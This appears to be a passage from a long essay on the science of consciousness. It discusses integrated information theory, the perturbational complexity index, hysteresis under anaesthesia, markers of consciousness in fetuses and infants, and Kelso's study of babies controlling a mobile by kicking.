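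A second Cogitate experiment should be more informative, because it compares pictures that people see with pictures they miss while playing a demanding video game. Dehaene has shown early results in which brain responses to the two differed from about 200 milliseconds, before participants knew they would have to report. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test in monkeys and mice. In this protocol, workspace theory no longer makes a strong prediction about disappearing pictures. That revision is legitimate, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of the theory on this point.

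### From one perception to the history of animals

Even if ignition is real and people become conscious of a word exactly when it happens, it doesn't follow that consciousness began suddenly in evolution. Participants in these experiments are conscious the whole time. Someone who misses the word "cinq" still sees the screen and the other letters. Ignition changes what they are conscious of, but the evolutionary question is how creatures came to be conscious of anything.

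As the equation shows, feedback can also strengthen gradually until it produces a sudden jump. This could happen as a child develops, and researchers have looked for slower versions of the ignition signal in infants.

Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical in adult brains. But he argues that the abilities associated with consciousness form something close to a continuum across animals, and that a sudden beginning in evolution would be more plausible if animals fell into two groups, one with a wide range of these abilities and one without them. The workspace could have developed along this continuum as learning became more open-ended, if Jablonka and Ginsburg are right that such learning needs an architecture much like a workspace. In that case, the workspace evolved because it helped animals learn from their actions, even though it can now ignite without movement, as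 in a paralysed person.

A believer in sudden onset can reply that some animal must have been the first with feedback strong enough for ignition, which in the equation means *w* above 0.4. But that animal's jump would have been minute. Feedback in a real brain also probably varies with alertness and between circuits, so the same animal might have crossed the threshold many times a day. The believer could still say that the first tiny jump was the first tiny experience, but the experiments on adults don't support this, because they concern jumps that are already large.

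Evidence of graded perception is no better as a guide to how consciousness evolved, because a person who reports a brief glimpse of a grating may be definitely conscious even if the experience is faint.

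## Brain complexity, sleep and anaesthesia

Experiments on ignition compare what people do and don't notice while they are awake. Researchers can study how experience as a whole begins by looking at people who lose and regain it within hours, as seems to happen in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia. One popular idea is that a brain becomes conscious once its complexity passes a critical level. To test this, researchers first have to say what kind of complexity matters.

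### Why counting neurons fails

The number of neurons, the simplest candidate, isn't enough on its own to explain consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, point out that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons. People who lose part or nearly all of it to a stroke or injury walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but they don't complain that their experience has dimmed. A brain might still need some minimum number of neurons to be conscious, such as the 100,000 that Feinberg and Mallatt tentatively suggest.

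In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi attributed the difference to wiring. Patches of the cerebellum work largely independently. Areas of the cerebral cortex are specialised too, but they interact quickly and extensively. The cerebellum also helps coordinate movement, so having a lot of machinery for skilled action isn't enough for experience either. An action-based theorist can accept this, since the cerebellum is only part of an animal dealing with its surroundings.

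### What Φ measures

Tononi developed this contrast into integrated information theory. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from features they think every experience has and ask what a physical system would need to account for them. One feature is unity. Someone who sees a bed against a white wall has a single experience of the whole scene, not separate experiences of its left and right halves. They conclude that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, in a way that its parts would not if separated.

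Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. Averaged over all four possible starting states, that outcome has a probability of one in four. The theory measures how much the present state specifies the next one as:

information = *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability of the next state given the present one, and *q* is that next state's average probability over all starting states. For the two units this gives 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits.

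To test for integration, the theorist cuts the connections between the units by replacing their signals with random noise. Cutting the connection from A to B halves the probability of the correct outcome, which loses 1 bit. Cutting both connections loses 2 bits. The pair is integrated because every way of dividing it loses information. If each unit copied its own last state instead, the pair would still have 2 bits of information, but separating the units would lose none of it, so they would be two separate systems.

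A network that passes signals in only one direction also has no integrated information, because its later layers have no effect on its earlier ones. This is true however many layers it has and however intelligent its output seems.

The full calculation covers causes as well as effects, and scores a system by the division that makes the least difference to it. This score, φₛ, determines which sets of units are conscious. For a conscious system, Φ is the sum of the integrated information in the causes and effects that its parts specify, and in the overlaps between them. Albantakis and colleagues identify Φ with the quantity of consciousness.

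### A graded amount and a sharp border

Many overlapping sets of neurons in one brain could have a score above zero. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the set with the highest score is conscious. In a small example from Albantakis and colleagues, one unit alone scores 0.06, that unit and a second together score 0.17, and all three units score 0.13, so only the pair is conscious. The third unit still influences the pair, but as part of its surroundings.

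If the connections changed until the trio scored higher than the pair, the border would jump outwards to include the third unit. Tononi and Koch predict a similar jump in people. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and if traffic through them fell gradually, a tiny further reduction would at some point split one mind into two. The same rule implies that two people in conversation don't form a third mind, because each brain is far more integrated than the pair.

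The amount of experience has no such critical point above zero. The theory identifies experience with a system's integrated causal structure, so a system is conscious if it has the highest score in its neighbourhood, even if that score is tiny. Tononi and Koch accept that a circuit with one light sensor and one memory element would have a trace of experience. They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat. They think some small group of neurons probably has a score above zero even in dreamless sleep.

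This makes the theory a poor match for the idea of a critical level of complexity. It is also hard to use the theory to say when experience began in evolution. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue that the theory divides all of space into conscious systems with no gaps, most of them with almost no content. If so, evolution produced richer experience but not the first experience, much as in Velmans's continuity theory. Tononi and Koch disagree, holding that a grain of sand has no experience. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the minimal cases "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for more complex ones, which would bring back a threshold only by definition.

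The theory's explanation of the cerebellum is also in dispute. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* (2023), which defends a rival theory, points out that Tononi and his colleagues now allow for many tiny conscious systems there. It argues that these could not be separate from the main conscious system, because the cortex has so many connections with the rest of the brain. But systems can be connected without overlapping, as two people are when they talk. The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate where the borders between these systems fall.

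Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. The formula requires the next state to depend only on the present one, whereas in the usual models of brain activity it also depends on earlier states. They also doubt that Φ by itself measures how conscious something is. A grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough, but they argue that it would experience an empty space in which nothing ever happens.

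### What is left for action to do

Integrated information theory gives action no essential role in experience. Albantakis and colleagues think some dreams and drug states show that an experience can lack will, a sense of self or reference to the world. Their calculation treats everything outside the system as a fixed background. The theory can therefore account for Scott Smith's experience under curare. According to the theory, behaviour isn't enough for experience either, since a one-way network could in principle behave just like a conscious brain for a limited time and feel nothing.

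Action may still explain why integrated brains evolved. Tononi and Koch cite simulations in which artificial creatures evolved for 60,000 generations to get through mazes, and the better adapted creatures had more integrated information. They suggest that an integrated brain can fit more functions into a limited number of neurons. This is a reasonable explanation of why integration increased, but it doesn't show that the creatures felt anything or suggest that consciousness began suddenly.

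### A pulse and a compressed recording

Because researchers can't calculate Φ for a brain, they use simpler measures that the theory inspired. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. It measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is:

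1. A coil against the scalp delivers a magnetic pulse that activates a patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this 150 times or more and average the responses.
2. Sixty electrodes record the brain's electrical activity for the next 300 milliseconds, and a computer model estimates where in the cortex it came from.
3. For each place and moment, the researchers write 1 if the pulse produced statistically significant activity and 0 if it didn't.
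4. A compression algorithm counts how many new patterns it needs to describe the resulting table.
5. The researchers divide this count by roughly the number that a random table of the same size, with the same share of 1s, would need.

In a simplified example with four brain regions and four moments, the compression algorithm reads the digits from left to right and starts a new pattern each time it completes a run that hasn't occurred before.

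| Response to the pulse | Activity in regions 1 to 4 | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Only one region responds | 1111 0000 0000 0000 | 3 |
| All regions respond in the same way | 1100 1100 1100 1100 | 4 |
| Each region responds differently | 0110 1000 1110 0101 | 7 |

The patterns in the middle row are 1, 10, 01 and then a long repetition. In the last row they are 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0010 and a final 1. Both rows have the same number of 1s, so their pattern counts differ because of how the activity is arranged. A high count requires activity that spreads to many regions and differs between them.

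For a real recording, the last step is:

PCI = *c* × log₂*L* / (*L* × *H*)

*H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *p* is the share of 1s. The formula is meant for tables far larger than the toy ones.

Casali and colleagues showed that a widespread brain response doesn't guarantee a high PCI. In one person, the same pulse gave a PCI of 0.51 during waking and 0.21 during deep sleep, when the response was brief and local. A stronger pulse during sleep activated much of the cortex, but the PCI rose only to 0.23 because the regions responded so uniformly.

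### How the cut-off was set

Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people and 20 patients with severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times but show only reflexes, while minimally conscious patients sometimes behave purposefully.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep, deep sedation or anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
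| Lighter sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best separated conscious from unconscious people. They used a benchmark group of 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been having experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 classified all of them correctly. The conscious cases included people who were dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but having vivid experiences.

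The researchers then applied the cut-off to 81 patients, as Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) describe in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. Thirty-six of the 38 minimally conscious patients scored above it. Of the 43 patients in a vegetative state, 13 had no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had a low PCI and 9 scored above the cut-off.

Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test on 24 patients in Moscow. Of these, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above the cut-off for consciousness. Six months later, one of those four vegetative patients had become minimally conscious, two hadn't improved, and the researchers had no information on the fourth. The vegetative patients' high scores may have revealed hidden consciousness or been mistakes. The benchmark can't show which, because it included only people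 who could eventually report what they had experienced.

PCI works well as a clinical test because it doesn't depend on the patient's senses or muscles. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review from 2026, gives this as a reason to use magnetic pulses in patients who may be unable to perceive or respond. The results are good evidence that consciousness depends on the brain's internal organisation at the time, but weaker evidence for integrated information theory. Barrett and colleagues call PCI a stand-in for Φ, not an approximation to it, and think the results arguably fit global workspace theory equally well.

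### Is 0.31 a threshold in nature?

A cut-off can separate two groups perfectly without marking any sudden change. A certain height might separate every six-year-old in a village from every adult, although each adult grew past it gradually. The gap in Casali and colleagues' PCI scores, between 0.31 and 0.44, comes from comparing fully alert people with deeply unconscious ones. The researchers also lightly sedated six volunteers, and all six scored within the gap. The one person they measured while falling asleep did too, with a score of 0.39. The same person scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

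This counts against a large jump in PCI between the two states, but it doesn't show that experience was half present. The sedated volunteers still responded to a loud call or a gentle shake, so they may have been definitely conscious but drowsy. Averaging is also a problem, as it was in the ignition experiments. A brain that switched between two states during the several minutes of pulses might have an intermediate average response.

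*Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) simulated such pulses in computer models of people's brains and found no clear gap between the groups. A different version of the index averaged 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones, and the spread within each group was much larger than the differences between these averages. Simulated responses are a poor substitute for recordings, but the result suggests that the perfect separation at 0.31 depends partly on how researchers measure complexity.

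### Going under and coming round

Better evidence for an abrupt change comes from animals under anaesthesia. Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, found that mice woke at a lower dose than the one that had put them under, so the state of the brain doesn't depend only on how much of the drug it contains. Half of the mice went under when halothane made up 0.77 per cent of the air, but the concentration had to fall to 0.27 per cent before half of them woke. With isoflurane the gap was much smaller, from 0.90 to 0.83 per cent. Fruit flies also recovered at lower doses than those that had stopped them moving.

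Mice come round from an anaesthetic at a lower dose than the one that puts them under. This is not only because the drug leaves the body slowly, since their brains also contained less of it when they came round than when they went under. Genes also affect the gap. Mice that couldn't make noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, went under isoflurane a little more easily than their siblings, but half of them came round only when the dose fell to 0.37 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent for the siblings. Restoring noradrenaline in the brain brought the figure back to normal. In flies with a mutation that reduces sleep, the gap between the two doses almost disappeared.

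Friedman and colleagues call this resistance to changing state "neural inertia". They compare it to agar, which melts at 85°C but doesn't set again until it cools to 40°C, so at 60°C it may be solid or liquid depending on whether it was heated or cooled to that temperature. Similarly, in the equation for ignition, when feedback is strong, activity that has switched on stays on after the input falls. Neural inertia is therefore good evidence that waking and anaesthesia are two stable states with a barrier between them.

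The experiments on mice and flies are weaker evidence about experience because the researchers judged consciousness by behaviour. They counted a mouse as unconscious when it no longer turned over from its back, and a fly when it kept still for five minutes. Sanders and Maze (2013), in *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia*, distinguish being unresponsive from being unconscious and from being disconnected from the surroundings. A mouse could stop responding abruptly while its experience faded slowly or continued. Even a rapid change could include a brief intermediate stage, as with freezing water.

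Recordings of brain activity support the findings from the animals' behaviour. *Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System* (2012) found evidence of inertia in individual brains, with slower changes during recovery than during loss of consciousness. However, it assumed that a particular rhythm in the thalamus and cortex reflected how alert the brain was. In people, *Differences between natural sleep and the anesthetic state* (2020) describes work by Katie Warnaby and colleagues in which the slow waves of anaesthesia persisted during recovery, when very little of the drug remained.

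Researchers disagree about what causes neural inertia. *Mechanisms of hysteresis in human brain networks* (2018) notes that losing and regaining consciousness depend on partly different circuits, so recovery isn't simply induction in reverse. *The Inert Brain* (2021) proposes that neural inertia is a form of sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. If so, part of the apparent barrier to consciousness may be a delay in becoming fully alert.

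### Awake without experience, and the reverse

People can also have experiences without being awake, as in dreams, and can apparently be awake without having experiences, as in the vegetative state. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* (2022) therefore used machine learning to give brain recordings separate scores for arousal and awareness. The awareness score correlated strongly with PCI in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury (0.77 to 0.89).

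These dissociations make it hard to time the return of experience. A patient who suddenly obeys a command has regained hearing, understanding and muscle control, but may already have been dreaming a minute earlier. Sedatives that leave people easy to rouse, such as dexmedetomidine, could help because researchers can wake people and ask what they experienced. But *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)*, a pilot study protocol published in 2025, notes that nobody yet knows how dexmedetomidine affects measures like PCI while people are unresponsive.

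### Recovery from anaesthesia as a model of evolution

In *Evolution of Consciousness*, the anaesthetists Mashour and Alkire (2014) propose using recovery from anaesthesia to study how consciousness evolved. Patients usually recover in stages. They breathe for themselves, then react to pain or open their eyes, then follow commands, and regain more demanding mental abilities last. Researchers can watch this happen in a few hours, repeat it, and ask people afterwards what they experienced.

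Mashour and Alkire suggest measuring Φ during recovery to find the level at which human consciousness returns, then comparing it with the level in other species when they are awake. Given Barrett and colleagues' criticisms, researchers would have to use a stand-in for Φ, such as PCI, and show that a given value means the same thing in a bird's brain as in a human one.

Mashour and Alkire's main evidence is a 2012 brain-imaging study by Jaakko Långsjö and colleagues. When volunteers began to follow commands again, activity had returned mainly in the brainstem, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and part of the frontal lobe called the anterior cingulate, with little involvement of the rest of the cortex. Since many of these structures are evolutionarily very old, Mashour and Alkire infer that the basic mechanisms of consciousness go back to the earliest vertebrates. They concede that the activity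 may partly reflect the test itself rousing the volunteers, and that using spoken commands makes it hard to separate experience from language.

Mashour and Alkire also think that consciousness may have its roots in movement. A young sea squirt uses a simple nervous system to swim to a suitable surface, then attaches itself and digests its nervous tissue. They doubt that sea squirts feel anything, but they take the example to suggest that nervous systems first served movement. Their account therefore combines a possible origin in action with a test based only on the brain.

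The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the order in which parts of the brain recover to the order in which they evolved. The brainstem may recover early because the modern human cortex needs it to work, not because the brainstem alone once supported experience. Mashour and Alkire reject the old theory that an embryo's development replays its species' evolution. There is even less reason to expect recovery from an anaesthetic to replay it, since the drug temporarily disrupts a brain that has already finished developing.

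## When consciousness begins in a human life

Someone coming round from an anaesthetic has been conscious before, but a newborn or a fetus may be having its first experiences. It also can't describe them or follow instructions. Until the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on babies without anaesthesia. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links this to a common belief among doctors that newborns reacted to injury only automatically and felt no pain.

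In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people at two conferences, and 75 per cent thought that newborns are typically conscious. When asked when consciousness first develops, 44 per cent chose the period between 24 weeks of gestation and birth, 13 per cent an earlier stage of pregnancy, 10 per cent birth, 13 per cent the first six months of life, and 6 per cent a later age. Only about a fifth of the people registered for the conferences answered. The questionnaire also had no question about whether consciousness begins gradually, so anyone who thinks it takes several months had to pick one period or choose "agnostic".

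*Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes early-onset from late-onset views. On an early-onset view, consciousness begins at birth or shortly afterwards, or perhaps in the last three months of pregnancy. On a late-onset view, it requires abilities that children are unlikely to have before their first birthday. Late-onset views often come from higher-order theories, which imply that a baby who can't yet think about its own mind has no conscious experience.

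Infants may keep track of their own minds earlier than this argument assumes. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* describes an experiment in which a face flashed on one side of a screen for 50 to 300 milliseconds. Infants too young to talk looked towards one side and waited for the face to return. If the face had been visible for long enough, they tended to wait longer when they had looked towards the correct side, so they seem to have had some sense of whether they were right. A higher-order theorist could reply that waiting longer requires only a stronger signal from the eyes, not a thought about one's own mind.

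### The limit at about 24 weeks

Most signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus. Frohlich and Bayne (2024) point out in *Markers of consciousness in infants* that the synapses carrying these signals into the cortex form only at about 24 or 25 weeks of gestation. If consciousness depends on the thalamus and cortex working together, a younger fetus can't be conscious. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development* reaches a similar conclusion, though its literature search found only eight relevant papers.

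Frohlich and Bayne add evidence from spinal anaesthesia, which blocks signals from the body. Young infants who receive it go into a sleep-like state with slow brain waves. They infer that a young brain needs sensory input to stay conscious, so an even less mature brain could hardly be conscious without it. Scott Smith's case doesn't count against this, because curare left his senses working.

The limit gives only the earliest date at which consciousness could begin, and that date is imprecise because the connections take time to grow. The limit also holds only if experience needs the cortex, which Merker denied. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) develop a view like Merker's, attributing consciousness to two systems in the upper brainstem. One keeps the brain awake, and the other, the periaqueductal gray, gives experience its pleasant or unpleasant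 quality.

Some neurons in these systems appear at six to eight weeks of gestation, and spontaneous electrical activity in the brainstem increases at 12 to 15 weeks. Between 23 and 28 weeks, fetuses stop responding to a repeated vibration but respond again to a new stimulus. By 28 weeks they alternate between active and quiet sleep. Sal-Sarria and colleagues think that consciousness develops "along a continuum" and that the third trimester is the most likely time for it to begin.

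Their timeline is better evidence that the brainstem develops gradually than that experience does. They assess the evidence for mental life at each stage, and it gets stronger as the weeks pass. But it could get stronger in the same way if experience had begun abruptly at 26 weeks. Some of the behaviour is also weak evidence of experience, since even the Mimosa plant learns in this way.

Other researchers have proposed that consciousness begins suddenly at birth. The neonatologist Hugo Lagercrantz emphasises a surge of noradrenaline, which makes the newborn alert within seconds. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested in *What Do Babies Really Know?* that a fetus may feel no more than an adult in dreamless sleep, and that birth and the first breath may trigger its first experience. This is one of the few proposals based on an abrupt biological change, which a sudden account requires.

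Sal-Sarria and colleagues object that fetuses respond to stimuli and have organised brain activity well before birth. This isn't decisive, because both can occur during sleep. But the birth view does have the odd consequence that a baby born ten weeks early would be conscious while a more mature fetus still in the womb would not. Someone who thinks of birth as waking up could accept this, but would have to explain why the fetus never wakes on its own.

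### A cluster of markers

Infants can't report their experiences, so researchers can't check any single sign of consciousness against what an infant says. Frohlich and Bayne therefore take several signs that indicate consciousness in adults and ask whether they appear at around the same age in infants. A sign's presence is evidence of consciousness only if the sign rarely occurs without it, and its absence is evidence against consciousness only if nearly every conscious being has the sign. This is why an infant's inability to talk doesn't show that it lacks consciousness.

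| Marker | Earliest evidence | What happens in adults |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated activity in the default-mode and attention networks | Birth | It returns as people recover consciousness |
| Response to a break in a longer pattern of sounds | Birth, and disputed evidence from 35 weeks of gestation | It generally occurs only in conscious people |
| Attentional blink | About 5 months | People fail to notice a stimulus that comes soon after another |
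| McGurk effect | 5 months, less consistently at 4 | It disappears when people don't consciously see the speaker's lips |

The evidence about brain networks comes from *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness in full-term and preterm infants*, a 2022 study by Hu, Cusack and Naci. In nearly 300 full-term newborns, activity in the default-mode network and in a network for directing attention affected each other, as in adults. The same was true of 73 premature babies by the time they reached full-term age. This interaction is more informative than the default-mode network alone, which persists in disconnected hemispheres and can persist in deep sleep. But a network can be ready to support consciousness before it does so. Frohlich and Bayne conclude only that newborns plausibly have at least brief periods of experience.

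To test how babies respond to patterns, researchers play short groups of tones. Suppose a baby hears three low tones and a high one, over and over. The high tone breaks the pattern within each group, but after many repetitions the whole group becomes familiar. A group of four low tones then breaks the longer pattern, even though its tones are all the same. Conscious, attentive adults produce a late brain response, the P300, to this kind of surprise. Researchers have found similar responses in three-month-olds and newborns.

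In 2021 Julia Moser and colleagues reported the response in fetuses from 35 weeks. The neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz doubts that it means the same thing in fetuses, because they didn't respond to the odd tone within a group. They may have heard each group as a single sound. A rare group would then be just an unusual sound, which a brain can detect without consciousness. The newborn evidence is stronger, but it also calls for caution, because in the adult experiments on masked faces a late response of this kind disappeared when people no longer had to report what they saw.

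In the McGurk effect, people who are played the sound "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often hear "da". Experiments in which adults don't consciously see the lips suggest that this combination of sound and sight needs consciousness, although simpler combinations of the senses may not. Infants show the effect consistently from five months, so it is reasonable to infer that they are conscious by then. However, an immature brain might combine sounds and lip movements in some other way. Using several markers of consciousness reduces the risk that one is misleading, but they could all mean something different in infants because researchers validated them in adults.

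### A slow version of ignition

Jean-Rémy Hochmann and Sid Kouider found that the attentional blink lasted about 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds, compared with 200 milliseconds in three-year-olds and adults on the same task. By seven or eight months the blink may be much shorter. Tsurumi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional Blink in 7- to 8- Month-Old Infants*, showed infants a rapid stream of pictures containing two faces. The infants could identify both faces when they were 800 milliseconds apart, but missed the second when the gap was 200 milliseconds. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how fast the blink shortens.

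Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues (2013), in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, looked for the brain response that workspace theorists associate with ignition. They showed masked faces to 80 infants aged 5, 12 or 15 months, varying how visible the faces were. In every age group, a late wave of activity increased disproportionately once the faces passed the expected threshold of visibility. A comparable response begins at about 300 milliseconds in adults. It began at about 750 milliseconds in the older infants, and in the five-month-olds it was weaker and began at about 900 milliseconds.

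These results show a sudden change on one timescale and a gradual change on another. Even at five months, a face seems to trigger a threshold response, and that response becomes faster and stronger over the following months. The equation for ignition also gives a small jump when feedback has only just become strong enough to produce one. The experiment can't show whether the infants' feedback developed this way, because it didn't include anyone younger than five months.

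The infants also could not confirm when they saw a face. Bower (2013), in *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*, reported that some researchers doubted whether the responses corresponded to conscious experience. Even if they do, the responses may mark when an infant became aware of a face rather than when it first became conscious.

Slowness alone doesn't suggest weaker consciousness, since a person who takes a second to see a face may still see it clearly. According to *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life*, nine-month-olds can sort pictures into categories about three times as fast as four-month-olds. Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026), in *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, suggest that the brain's visual hierarchy is largely in place early in life, but immature myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, slows it down.

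Other experiments seem to support a later date. In adults, masking may work by disrupting feedback between visual areas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2021 study by Nakashima and colleagues in which infants younger than six or seven months didn't show the usual masking effects. Recurrent processing theory says that visual experience requires such feedback. If the theory is right, this result suggests that infants this young may not be visually conscious.

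But these infants detected pictures that adults would have missed, so they may have seen more than adults. Something similar happens when each eye receives a different image and one image prevents adults from noticing the other. In *The Development of Binocular Suppression in Infants*, infants of two to three months scored 57 per cent on a measure of detecting a hidden face, where chance was 50, and infants of four to five months scored 51 per cent. Both studies' results could mean that young infants see the hidden picture, or that they respond to it without experiencing it. Nakashima's result is also hard to reconcile with that of Kouider and colleagues, who found the expected effects of masking at five months.

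### Do different ages mean a gradual beginning?

Some of the markers are present at birth, while others become reliable only at about five months. A gradualist might take this as evidence that consciousness develops piece by piece, much as Godfrey-Smith thinks it did in evolution.

This inference is weak because markers may appear long after the thing they reveal. A town's earliest surviving letter may date from 1820, its earliest map from 1835 and its earliest photograph from 1850, but this doesn't show that the town came into existence over thirty years. Frohlich and Bayne rely on the same point when they say that the absence of an insensitive marker doesn't count against consciousness. A newborn without an adult-like McGurk effect may be conscious but bad at combining sounds with lip movements.

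The different ages are more of a problem for using the cluster to establish a precise date. Frohlich and Bayne conclude that consciousness is likely by five months, if not earlier, which gives only the latest likely date. The markers would support gradualism only if the abilities they measure are parts of experience itself. On Godfrey-Smith's view, that is plausible for attention and for combining the senses, but the infant data don't establish it.

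The infant data suggest that experience changes a great deal after it begins. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, infants are probably aware of fewer things at once than adults and take longer to understand what is in front of them. But they can distinguish sounds from other languages that adults find hard to tell apart. Their experience may therefore be poorer than an adult's in some ways and broader in others, so a single scale from less to more conscious seems unsuitable for babies too.

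### Complexity before and after birth

Researchers can't ethically use the magnetic pulses needed to measure the perturbational complexity index on very young brains, but they can record a baby's spontaneous brain activity instead. This activity is generally less complex in quiet sleep than in active sleep, the infant counterpart of REM sleep. Its complexity also increases gradually around birth, which Frohlich and Bayne consider consistent with consciousness emerging gradually soon after birth.

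Fetal recordings complicate this. When researchers played sounds to fetuses and measured the brain's magnetic signals, the complexity of the response fell with gestational age, especially in males. The recordings captured only one signal at a time, so they couldn't show how activity differed between parts of the brain, which is central to the adult index. A more mature brain might also respond to a sound in a more orderly way without being less conscious. Frohlich and Bayne propose using sounds or smells instead of magnetic pulses and recording from many places at once.

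Even if such a test worked, a smooth rise in a baby's score might mean only that the baby's experience was getting richer. An abrupt rise at a particular age would be more informative, because it could reflect the abrupt change that sudden-onset accounts require.

### Piaget and the rattle

The psychologist Jean Piaget started from what babies do, whereas all these markers concern what happens inside the brain. He called roughly the first two years of life the sensorimotor stage, because he thought infants come to understand the world by acting on it and noticing what happens. They begin with reflexes such as sucking, repeat movements that have interesting effects, and later combine these movements to reach a goal. On this account, a baby gradually constructs the distinction between itself and the objects around it.

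Piaget observed his son Laurent at two months and 27 days, with a string connecting the baby's right arm to a rattle. The first shake frightened Laurent, but after two or three he was swinging his right arm regularly and keeping his left almost still. Piaget wrote that "conscious coordination seems definite". He was observing only one child, his own, and describing deliberate action. His theory explains how babies come to know things, so it doesn't imply that a baby has no experience before it learns to act on purpose.

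Acting also starts well before birth. Spontaneous movements appear at about seven and a half weeks of gestation, as Fujihira and Taga (2023) note in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*. Jonathan Delafield-Butt and Anna Ciaunica argue that the fetus's sensing and moving could support consciousness as early as the second trimester. Frohlich and Bayne reject such early dates because the fetus lacks the connections between thalamus and cortex. Their objection holds only if consciousness requires the cortex. Still, the movements alone don't show that the fetus feels anything.

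### Sixteen babies and a mobile

In 1969 Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee tied ribbons from babies' ankles to mobiles above their cots. Within minutes, these babies were kicking three or four times as much as babies whose mobiles moved regardless of what they did. Psychologists usually explained this as learning from a reward. Kelso (2016), in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency*, argued that this is how babies first discover that they can make things happen.

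Kelso's explanation is a feedback loop. A baby kicks for no particular reason, the mobile moves, and the sight, sound and tug on the foot make the baby kick more. The central equation is:

dδ/dt = *a* × *y*² − *k* × δ

Here δ is the force driving the kicks and *y* is the movement of the mobile. The coupling *a* measures how strongly the mobile's movement, together with the feel of kicking, excites the baby, and *k* is the rate at which the drive dies away. To simplify, suppose that harder kicks move the mobile so that *y*² always equals δ. The drive then changes at a rate of (*a* − *k*) × δ. If *k* is 0.5, the extra drive fades when *a* is 0.4 and grows when *a* is 0.6. In Kelso's full model, the growth stops when the baby and the mobile are moving about as much as they can.

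The critical value is a property of the whole loop, because neither the baby nor the mobile shows this runaway growth without the ribbon. Kelso's theory is therefore a clearer example than Humphrey's of a sudden change that depends on engagement with the world.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tested the idea on 16 infants aged three to four months, using cameras that tracked their feet and the mobile 100 times a second. The experiment had four phases:

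1. The mobile stayed still while the infant moved freely.
2. An experimenter moved the mobile, regardless of what the infant did.
3. Ribbons from one foot let the infant control the mobile, for up to six minutes.
4. The experimenter detached the ribbons and the mobile stayed still.

Infants moved 34 per cent less when the experimenter was moving the mobile than when it was still, so they weren't simply kicking with excitement at a moving toy. After the experimenter attached the ribbons, foot movement averaged 6.4 metres per minute in the first minute and 10.1 in each infant's most active minute. Movement stayed at about 10.3 after the ribbons came off, and some infants were visibly frustrated. Sloan and colleagues conclude that the infants expected the mobile to respond.

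To find a moment of discovery, the researchers looked for the sharpest rise in each infant's rate of movement. Some infants had a large burst early on, while others sped up more slowly or later. Infant 104, a boy, nearly doubled his rate about 95 seconds after gaining control. Infant 120, a girl, was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. The traditional measure would have classed both as having learned.

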